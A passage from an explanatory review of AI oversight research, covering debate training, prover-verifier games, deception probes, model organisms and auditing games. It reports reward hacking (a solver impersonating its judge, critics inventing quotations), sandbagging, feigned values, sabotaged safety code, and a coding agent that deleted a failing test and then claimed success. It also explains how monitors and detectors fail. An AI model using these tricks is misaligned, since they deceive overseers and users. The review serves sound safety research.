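The judge was just as accurate when debaters had no chance to reply as when debates had two rounds. Refutation was supposed to be the main reason debate works, but it did not noticeably help the judge. An opponent may have helped mostly by discouraging unsupported claims during training, because such claims look weak next to an argument with evidence.

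Arnesen and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for why accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues picked the most persuasive of sixteen consultancy arguments. The judge in that experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so it was unusually easy to exploit.

### A weak judge training a stronger model

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) removed the assigned answers and let the model solve problems itself. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge instead of human judges. Reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the task better.

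The model in training came from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The tasks were competition mathematics problems, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of them on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

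In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and its reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge voted, and its reward was the remaining share of the votes. Both copies learned at the same time.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell as reward kept rising |
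| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% | Roughly level |

The critic recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth, since (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45. The gain at peak accuracy is only two points, and the DeepMind team consider the stability more important. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

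Without a critic, the model learned to pose as the judge or an opponent in comments it inserted into its solutions. It did this in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the model still took shortcuts and sometimes called problems flawed, but it did not develop the impersonation or the other blatant tricks.

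A judge's weaknesses may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, success at winning the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than success at solving them. The team suggests this is because the same trick may fool the judge on every problem, whereas each solution requires different mathematics.

Some obvious alternatives failed. The model exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one, and requiring solutions to proceed in numbered steps lowered accuracy. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the model was no better than no critic.

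### When the critic exploits the judge

An opponent trained for approval has the same incentive to mislead as the model it is meant to check. In the DeepMind team's first debate runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The team therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, though this has a drawback, since some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. They think that debate training with current models will, by default, lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

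Even with the limit, critics learned some bad habits. Early in training, they often conceded that a solution was correct, but later they rarely did. Some of their objections identified real gaps, while others quibbled about the problem's wording. When the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and capping its replies at fifty words, the critic invented quotations and made false accusations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first model reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge, although both models now resorted to capital letters and bold type.

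Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, saw a critic dominate more completely. Their weaker judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the critic spoke last. It learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version, it first agreed that the solution was correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when nobody could reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

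The accuracy of the solutions nevertheless kept rising, and with the weaker judge it stayed above that of a model trained without a critic. Elasky and colleagues' account of training errors helps explain how. A judge that accepts a wrong solution rewards flawed work, while one that rejects a correct solution only withholds a reward. A critic that makes the judge too harsh may therefore do less damage than having no critic. Wells and colleagues did only one training run per method and put more effort into the debate prompts than into the baseline's, so they treat the improvement as an early sign.

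They also disagree with the DeepMind team about how well debate protects the judge. In their experiments, the judge's verdicts became less accurate during debate training, while in DeepMind's they stayed about as reliable. DeepMind attributes this partly to its harder problems, which left both the solver and the critic with something to learn. The word limit in DeepMind's experiments may also have contributed.

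### Prompts, best-of-N and training

A prompt sets how a model behaves at the start of training, but the reward can override it. The DeepMind team told one critic to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and told another to present the strongest case against them. After training, both critics behaved adversarially in the same ways.

The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it complied, though its solutions contained inexplicable leaps of logic and occasional slips such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, it began to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver with the ordinary prompt, apparently because it could win the judge's approval more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge, however, kept inventing flaws because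 it was rewarded for doing so.

Best-of-N sampling applies pressure from the judge but doesn't change the model. If a deceptive argument has probability q of appearing in any one attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

An argument that appears once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in N = 16 attempts. Training can make the argument slightly more common each time the argument succeeds.

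Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) found that even best-of-N can exploit a weak judge. On a set of programming problems, picking the solutions the judge liked best raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, and choosing the critic's most effective objections brought no further measurable benefit. DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest instead that the critic has to keep learning. The results might differ because of how the models were optimized. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that best-of-N treats each question separately, so it can't discover one trick that works on all of them. A model in training has thousands of attempts to find such a trick against a fixed critic.

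### Selected errors without a plan

In approval training, the judge's reactions determine which falsehoods the model learns to repeat. The model isn't instructed to lie, so its manner shows no traces of such an instruction. Approval training is therefore a much better source of errors selected for getting past the judge than assigning wrong answers at random, and nobody has to know the judge's weaknesses in advance.

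The same pressure leads the model to use its tricks indiscriminately. DeepMind's solver impersonated the judge in nearly every answer, so anyone who read a few of them would have noticed. A model that deceived strategically would have reason to save such a trick for when it mattered.

The DeepMind team could also measure the solver's decline on problems with known answers, but a deceptive model might have behaved well on those problems. A deceptive model would also need to deceive more than one judge, and the consultants' methods in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment worked poorly on another model.

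The solver that abandoned its instruction to give wrong answers does not show that debate training would reform a strategically deceptive model, either. That solver had nothing to gain from wrong answers, and the reward favoured correct ones. A model with its own aim might also solve the problems correctly during training, because that would be the best way to preserve the aim. The DeepMind team call their prompts a relatively mild stress test and leave models with learned misaligned behaviour to future work.

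## Experiments that train models to mislead

As DeepMind's solver showed, an instruction to mislead may not survive training unless the reward supports it. Some experimenters therefore reward the deception directly.

### An objective with two overseers

The simplest such reward is the mixture from adversarial evaluation, a × (weak overseer's score) − (1 − a) × (reference score). The reference score comes from a more reliable source, such as an expert or an answer key.

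Suppose a model could write any of four programs. A rushed reviewer and an expert with a full set of tests each score every program out of ten. The last column gives the reward at a = 0.75.

| Program | Reviewer | Expert | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and clearly written | 8 | 8 | 4.00 |
| Polished, with a minor bug | 9 | 6 | 5.25 |
| Neat, with a serious hidden flaw | 8 | 1 | 5.75 |
| Does not run | 2 | 0 | 1.50 |

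Training on the expert's score would favour the sound program, and training on the reviewer's score would favour the polished one. The mixed reward favours the program with the serious hidden flaw, which scores only one point lower than the polished program with the reviewer but five points lower with the expert. With these scores, this holds for any a between 1/7 and 5/6. Rewarding low expert scores alone would favour the program that doesn't run, which is no use to the experimenters because the reviewer already rejects it.

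The weighting can also go wrong when the overseer is good. If the reviewer always agreed with the expert, the reward would be (2a − 1) times their shared score, so any a below one half would reward openly bad work. To avoid this, experimenters can change the reward only where the overseers disagree, for example by using

weak overseer's score + s × (weak overseer's score − reference score),

where s is the strength of the incentive to mislead. At s = 0.75 the four programs earn 8, 11.25, 13.25 and 3.5, so the hidden flaw still wins. But a model facing a perfect overseer can now earn more only by doing better work.

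### A word game with flawed overseers

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, published in April 2025, uses a reward that stays the same when the overseers agree. An earlier formula without this property made training worse even when the overseer had no flaws.

The task is a simplified version of Codenames. A small Llama 2 model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a clue. A fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it guesses a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guessed.

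The overseers are also programs, so the researchers could give them precisely defined flaws. A negligent overseer ignores two of the bad words, and a biased one underestimates how similar two of them are to the clue. Both therefore tend to overrate clues. The reference overseer has no flaws.

The researchers compared three methods of oversight. In the basic method, the overseer estimates the score by itself. In the second, the model lists the words its clue is meant to suggest, and the overseer decides whether the guesser will pick all of them. The researchers call this consultancy, although nobody assigns a wrong answer. In the third, a critic model names bad words that it claims the guesser would pick before one of the listed words, and the overseer checks those claims. The results below compare ordinary training with training at an incentive strength of 0.75.

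| Method | Overseer | True score, ordinary | True score, with incentive | Overseer accuracy, ordinary and with incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 | 43%, 25% |
| Basic | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 | 41%, 22% |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 | 71%, 67% |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 | 71%, 65% |
| Critic | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 | 91%, 91% |
| Critic | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 | 72%, 65% |

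With the basic method and a negligent overseer, the incentive lowered the true score by more than a third, while the overseer's estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. Ordinary training had shown that the overseer overrated clues, but not how bad a clue could be and still get a high rating.

A third overseer, which skipped two of the good words and tended to underrate clues, shows that overseer accuracy can be misleading. Under the basic method, the incentive lowered the true score from 3.06 to 2.71 but raised the overseer's accuracy from 49% to 66%, because its low ratings were more often correct for the worse clues.

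The critic protected the negligent overseer because the overseer no longer had to search the bad words itself. As the researchers acknowledge, this followed from the rules of the game. The rules also made the critic unusually safe to rely on. Each objection was a claim about which of two words was more similar to the clue, so an unbiased overseer could check it exactly and reject a false objection, however persuasive. Only the model giving clues had an incentive to mislead, so the experiment did not test a critic trained to deceive.

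The researchers regard continued good performance under this incentive as a sign that an oversight method is robust, but they don't think it is enough to support claims about a real task. They also want an explanation of how the method compensates for the overseer's weaknesses, and an argument that it would do so in the same way on the real task. Their example is an overseer assessing draft legislation. AI assistance could help the overseer read the whole draft and predict its effects, but the overseer would still have to decide whether those effects served the law's goals. None of the three methods corrects a bias in that judgement.

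### Helpful and sneaky provers

OpenAI researchers had already trained a model to deceive a weaker one on a more natural task. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted to make solutions to school mathematics problems easy to check. They trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions and a weaker one, the verifier, to judge them. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment, pretraining the prover had taken about a thousand times as much computation as pretraining the verifier.

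In the prover's helpful role, training rewarded correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. In its sneaky role, training rewarded convincing but incorrect ones, with the answer key as the reference overseer. If the verifier scored a solution two points above the prover's average, the sneaky prover gained two points if the answer was wrong and lost two if it was right. It lost one point for any solution that scored below average, whether right or wrong.

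In each round, the researchers first trained a fresh verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then trained a fresh prover against it. The next verifier trained on any tricks that had worked in that round, so later provers had to find others.

An example in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover's errors changed between rounds. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the prover correctly found that Shawna was 9 but then claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader who checked only the arithmetic in this later solution would have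 found no error.

The sneaky prover needed more training steps with each round to find convincing wrong solutions. This didn't prove that the verifier was improving, because the helpful and sneaky provers shared one model and training for one role could interfere with the other. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate adversaries using three different rewards, and these also took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no adversary succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers from after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of adversary kept succeeding until round four.

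A larger verifier wasn't always better, since one as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the sneaky prover could predict this verifier's mistakes more easily, which would fit the theoretical argument that a deceptive model gains most when it has accurate information about its checker. They could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

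The verifier could also have learned to recognise the sneaky prover instead of its errors. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell the two provers' solutions apart almost perfectly, but in the last round it did little better than chance. When an alternative reward prioritised the assigned role over convincing the verifier, the solutions stayed easy to tell apart, and the sneaky prover did not consistently need more steps to succeed.

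### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions written to be checkable by a small model were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution and collected almost 16,000 judgements. The participants were not told whether their judgements were right. As training went on, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the last round, they judged these solutions about as accurately as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. When the researchers trained a model only to get correct answers, its solutions became so hard to follow that people made nearly twice as many errors in judging them.

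The evidence on the sneaky prover is much weaker. People judged its solutions fairly accurately at first and less accurately in later rounds, but this comes from a pilot with ten people who had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some or all of the decline. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. A separate check does suggest that the errors became more subtle. GPT-4 rated short portions of each wrong solution, and the average rating rose from round to round while the lowest stayed very low, apparently because the sneaky prover was confining its errors to a small part of an otherwise sound solution.

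Another version of the training had no sneaky role and trained the prover only to win the verifier's approval. The next verifier then learned from the resulting mistakes. Verifiers again became harder to exploit in this way, but their resistance to adversaries trained to mislead improved only in some cases. People didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions, though this result comes from the same pilot.

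### Later adversaries

Making solutions checkable reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a prover trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work. A solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. A sneaky translator learns to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. It receives the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it.

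The solver reached 57.0% accuracy on school mathematics, and the translated solutions reached 56.9%. A prover trained similarly to Kirchner and colleagues' reached only 22.3% with the same small models. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. But Kim and Lee reported only two rounds and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

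These experiments all need an answer key, which doesn't exist for most of the requests people make of a chatbot. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward model, which stands in for human raters in RLHF, by using a second reward model instead of an answer key. The adversary learned to write responses that the first model scored above average and the second scored very low. The second model didn't have to be better than the first, as long as it made different mistakes.

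The researchers attacked three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the adversary's response was worse than the alternative in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, compared with at most 24% for two simpler attacks. Many of the responses had obvious faults, such as nonsense in the middle of a long text. In a separate simulated test, the attack succeeded 93% of the time, but it never succeeded when the researchers dropped the requirement that the target give the response an above-average score. The adversary could then presumably earn its reward by writing openly bad text, like the program that doesn't run.

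Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these responses to the reward model's training data as examples of bad work, then attacked the new model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Models trained with the improved reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as models trained with an ordinary one. The method misses any response that fools both reward models. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. In the case where people confirmed 83% of the attacks, a large language model confirmed only 24%, possibly because the responses fooled it too.

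Other researchers have trained adversaries to corrupt single steps of an argument. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator turns a correct step into a wrong one and earns a reward if the checking model accepts the wrong step. *SPC* (2025) tests whether an altered step is harmful by having a model finish the solution several times from each version. The pair counts only if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This test replaces a human reference overseer, but it could reject subtle errors from which the model sometimes recovers.

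A critic can also learn to mislead. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025), a critic invents a mistake in a correct solution and wins if the solver changes its answer to a wrong one. The solver therefore practises resisting false objections, which the critic in the word game had no incentive to make.

Overseers may need to keep learning as their adversaries do. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that agents trained on search and shopping tasks eventually got past monitors that had caught some of their early deception. A monitor that adapted during training remained effective, even when it was smaller than the agent.

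### How much a failed attack proves

Training models to mislead removes some of the weaknesses of models assigned to lie. Training discourages confessing and arguing badly, because neither convinces the overseer. Kirchner and colleagues' prover also had little training as an assistant before the experiment, so there was less reason to worry that habits of honesty would hold it back. It still began with an instruction to add a subtle flaw, but its success depended on what it learned from thousands of the verifier's scores. A real deceiver might never get that much feedback from its overseer.

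When such an adversary succeeds, it reveals a real weakness in the overseer, but its failure is harder to interpret. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) explains that an attack on an image classifier may fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack is too weak. It proposes trying the attack on a modified classifier that is certain to have a weakness. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the original classifier is little evidence of robustness.

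The word game allows a similar check, because the researchers had built in the overseers' flaws. Under consultancy with a negligent overseer, the incentive lowered the trained model's true score by only 0.35, from 2.70 to 2.35. The researchers also tried a search program that sampled many clues and kept the one with the highest reward. With the same overseer and incentive, the program's true score fell by 1.07, from 2.16 to 1.09. The overseer would therefore accept much worse clues than the trained model had learned to give. The program may have found these clues by exploiting noise in the similarity measure, and the model's training had not fully converged.

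More training would not necessarily fix this. If an adversary fails in n independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of success per attempt is about 3/n, or 0.03% after ten thousand failures. But this limit applies only to the adversary's current way of choosing attempts. Reinforcement learning strengthens strategies that the model already tries sometimes, so it may never find a deception that needs several unusual steps and brings no reward until the last. A more capable model might work out the whole plan before its first attempt.

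The task also limits what the adversary can do. A school mathematics problem has a short solution, which leaves few places to hide an error. The sneaky prover also had to try to deceive on every problem, since its reward gave it no reason to answer honestly when a lie was likely to fail. Experimenters could change this by giving zero reward for an honest answer, a positive reward for an error that the overseer misses and a larger penalty for one that it catches. The adversary would then have a reason to lie only when it was likely to succeed, but the overseer would see fewer lies to learn from.

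## Evidence on whether instructed lies resemble lies a model chooses

Most of the lies in these experiments came from an instruction or a reward that the experimenters designed. Researchers can test whether such lies resemble the ones a model would choose for itself by building a lie detector from instructed lies and trying it on lies that nobody requested. If the detector still works, the two kinds of lie have something in common, but if it fails, instructed lies may be a poor stand-in.

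Many of these detectors are probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and estimates whether the model is lying. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the activations h₁, h₂ and so on at one point in the network and computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that known lies score high and honest statements score low. The model itself does not change.

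Testing whether a probe trained on instructed lies also detects lies a model chooses would not settle whether the two kinds are alike. The probe may transfer because it detects something that merely accompanies both, such as a contradiction with earlier text. If it doesn't transfer, it may just be a bad probe, or the new examples may not be lies at all. Probe results also reveal little about how hard a lie is for a judge to spot, because the judge reads the argument and doesn't see the activations. A strategic deceiver's lies might look the same internally as an assigned debater's and still be much better chosen.

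### Establishing that a model lied

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has such examples for strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome.

One framework for classifying deception in models comes from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. To tell a habit from a bluff, an experimenter can change what the victim believes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously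 sceptical, it is probably acting from habit.

It can also be unclear whether a trained model is deceiving by plan or by habit. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language. It may have planned to get around the monitor, or training may have left it with a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect the second but say that confirming this would need further investigation. The sleeper agents that Wen and colleagues' detector originally caught so well may also have been responding to their trigger by reflex.

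Instructed lies have a different problem, because the model may be playing a role. One honesty test casts the model as a Secret Service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and racing adrenaline. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts from this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model playing a role may, like an actor, say false things without trying to deceive anyone. An assigned debater is in a similar position, since it is openly part of the rules that one side will defend something false.

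A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept identifying itself as Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Smith and colleagues therefore think the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, which would make its answer a mistake rather than a lie.

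Some apparent lies come from conflicting instructions. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of tests for lie detectors. In an early version of one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model that meant to deceive the user would not have added the explanation. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the test.

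Researchers can avoid these difficulties by counting any statement that the model believes to be false as a lie, whatever its purpose. They then have to establish only what the model believes, not what it intends. They can look for the belief in the model's written reasoning, but this method labels a lie as honest whenever the model doesn't write about it. Smith and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring how much models then depended on written reasoning for complicated plans. That dependence is weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take longer than about 6 minutes.

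A model's actions can be better evidence of what it believes than what it says. If a model relies on a fact to do a task and then denies knowing it, the denial is hard to explain as a mistake.

### How well probes transfer between prompted lies

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on a model they had told to be honest or dishonest, or had placed in simple role-plays. They then tested the probes on more realistic scenarios, including one in which Llama 3.3 70B made an insider trade and hid it from its manager. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later found an error in how the published code set the threshold for flagging a reply. Correcting it reduced the 96% to 73.2%.

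This is still strong transfer, and nobody told the model to lie to its manager. But the scenario cast the model as a trading bot called Alpha with an elaborate background, so Smith and colleagues doubt that the lying was more than role-play.

*Among Us* (2025) tested similar probes in a social game where some players have to deceive the rest. The game assigns the deceptive role, but the model decides what to say and when to lie, so it has more freedom than a debater with an assigned answer. Probes trained on a model told to pretend to be dishonest reached an AUROC above 0.95 (chance is 0.50).

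Detectors have done much worse in other tests, and Kretschmar and colleagues found that they did about as well as guessing in many *Liars' Bench* settings. Researchers at Anthropic suspected that earlier detectors had failed because they were trained on lies that the tested models had not written. They collected models' own lies in 12 settings and trained the same models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types of lie. It reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on types left out of training, where larger models with no special training often did better.

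A detector can therefore work on one prompted lie and fail on another. This makes a failure on chosen lies harder to interpret, because the change of subject or situation might explain it. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that one group at the workshop found simple transcripts of instructed lying too easy or too unrealistic to be informative tests.

### Models trained to keep a secret

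Cooney and colleagues at AISI compared prompted lies with lies that a model had learned in training. They made 13 "model organisms", models that researchers give a flaw to study it, from two versions of the open model Qwen. Some assumed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. Others invented academic citations, promoted themselves, or deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English, and denied it when asked.

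To make each secret-keeping model, the researchers wrote instructions describing the secret and had the ordinary model answer about 2,000 questions while following them. A second model tidied the answers. The researchers then deleted the instructions and trained the ordinary model on the questions and tidied answers, so that it would keep the secret without being told to.

The researchers kept only lies where the model's reasoning showed that it knew the truth. They also checked whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. For example, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one model reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine form of the verb. On questions like this, the models made from the older Qwen used the intended gender 60% of the time, and those made from the newer one did so 78% of the time.

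The table shows median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on short true and false statements | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

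The two columns differ in the subject of the lies as well as their origin. To separate the two effects, Cooney and colleagues instructed the ordinary models to keep the gender secret. The first and third detectors did badly on this test too, so the type of secret may explain their poor results. The "did you lie?" probe scored 85%, which suggests that its drop on the trained models came from the training. This is the most direct evidence here that a detector's performance can depend on whether an instruction or training produced the lie.

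Some of the loss comes from the alarm threshold, which the researchers set using ordinary chatbot conversations. The first probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer three times out of four, but the threshold separated them poorly. An overseer who had no labelled lies for setting the threshold would have the same problem.

A fourth detector, a language model that read the reasoning, scored 82% on trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning, which gave this detector an advantage. They point out that all such work is circular, because researchers must detect a lie before they can prove that a model is lying, so every test set consists of lies that someone could detect. A strategic deceiver's lies might not be detectable.

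The model organisms also started out as instructed models, and Cooney and colleagues expect that they still somewhat resemble instructed models. A lie that developed in ordinary training might be even less like an instructed one. The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other tools.

### Training on more kinds of lie

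Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got better results with more data and larger probes in *Telling FIBS*. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 types, and half of the transcripts contain lies. Most add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation, followed by a reply that is either truthful or a lie. Almost all the lies contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so a reader can tell they are false without knowing anything about the model.

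The researchers first tested the probes on agents doing long computer tasks. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, then compared the probe's score for "no" with its score for "yes". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored only the agents' actions. The advantage was larger when false alarms were limited to 1% of steps. At that limit, the best probe on the largest Qwen agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than the main monitor did.

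These results show that a probe trained on artificial conversations can work in realistic tasks. But the researchers had instructed the agents to pursue a hidden side task, so the results don't show that the probe transfers to lies a model chooses.

Detection worked better on larger or more capable models in both studies. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did far worse on the smallest model of each family. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models and found that all four of their detectors tended to work better on more capable ones, but they checked this only for prompted lies.

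Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on lies that no experimenter had arranged. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions because of how their developers trained them. The probes separated these false answers from true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but it covers only answers that another model had rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful. A model can also repeat an official position it learned in training without planning anything.

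The third test used eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study. The probes reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with gender secrets. The best median AUROC among Cooney and colleagues' probes was 0.75. The two teams' tests differed in some ways, but better training data and larger probes seem to have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

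However, a much simpler method did as well as the probe. It asks the model whether it told the truth, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting the lie and to denying it, whichever answer the model gives. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The models were evidently not hiding the truth very thoroughly, and a capable deceiver might hide it better.

The lowest score, 0.63, was for the model that deliberately did badly at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had this goal when it denied having it. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the score rose to 0.93.

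Hollinsworth and colleagues built the eighth model themselves. It recommended a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers who asked about renting computer chips, and behaved normally with customers on the free plan. It denied having this goal to both groups. With a false alarm rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of the denials to free customers. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a persona for free customers that doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, a probe would flag nothing in a test that didn't bring out the persona that believes it has the goal.

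FAR.AI, where Hollinsworth and colleagues work, has since built *SynthDeception* (2026), a synthetic dataset of realistic agent scenarios in several fields, to test how well such probes work in new situations and on larger models.

All of these probes are meant to detect false statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues say they do not try to detect statements that are true but misleading. The human consultant who never mentioned the planted invoice could have done most of his deceiving without making a false statement for such a probe to detect.

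### Auditing games

Researchers have also tested whether auditors can find a secret without being told what it is. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to hide an aim or an ability, and another team investigates the model. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in the reward models used to score AI systems, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the aim. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model.

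Auditors did worse in a game that AISI reported in December 2025, which tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). They could not reliably distinguish models hiding an ability from models that lacked it. A hidden aim has to influence a model's behavior at some point, whereas a model hiding an ability only has to resemble a weaker model.

Researchers disagree about whether models deliberately trained to behave badly resemble naturally misaligned ones. Smith and colleagues point out that fine-tuning mainly shapes what a model does, so it may produce a reflex instead of a strategy. Training a model on documents that describe a false fact only sometimes makes it believe the fact, so researchers have to check whether it does, as they would for any other model. However, models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour have sometimes become worse in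 many other ways, so a deliberately trained habit could develop into something more like a general aim.

In another Anthropic study from 2025, the deception arose more naturally. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real training tasks, where the cheats earned rewards. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to feign good values and sabotage code for safety research, which nobody had rewarded. The researchers had supplied the cheats and chosen tasks that allowed them, but the model generalised from cheating to deception on its own.

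Ordinary models also deceive without being told to. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested models in 159 scenarios based on American court cases, where a model could misstate or hide an important fact but was not instructed to. Models behaved fraudulently in 3.0% of cases when advising a user, 14.7% when drafting a message and 21.4% when acting on the user's behalf. Individual models' rates ranged from almost zero to over 40%. Models hid facts more often than they misstated them, which is another reason to worry about detectors that look only for false statements.

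Deception of this sort also turns up in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests had been converted. Ignorance does not explain the false report, but the agent may have reported success out of habit. Distinguishing that from a deliberate lie would take the same kind of experiment. Examples like this would be a harder and more relevant test for detectors than instructed lies, if researchers could agree on which of them to call lies.

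### When a model suspects a test

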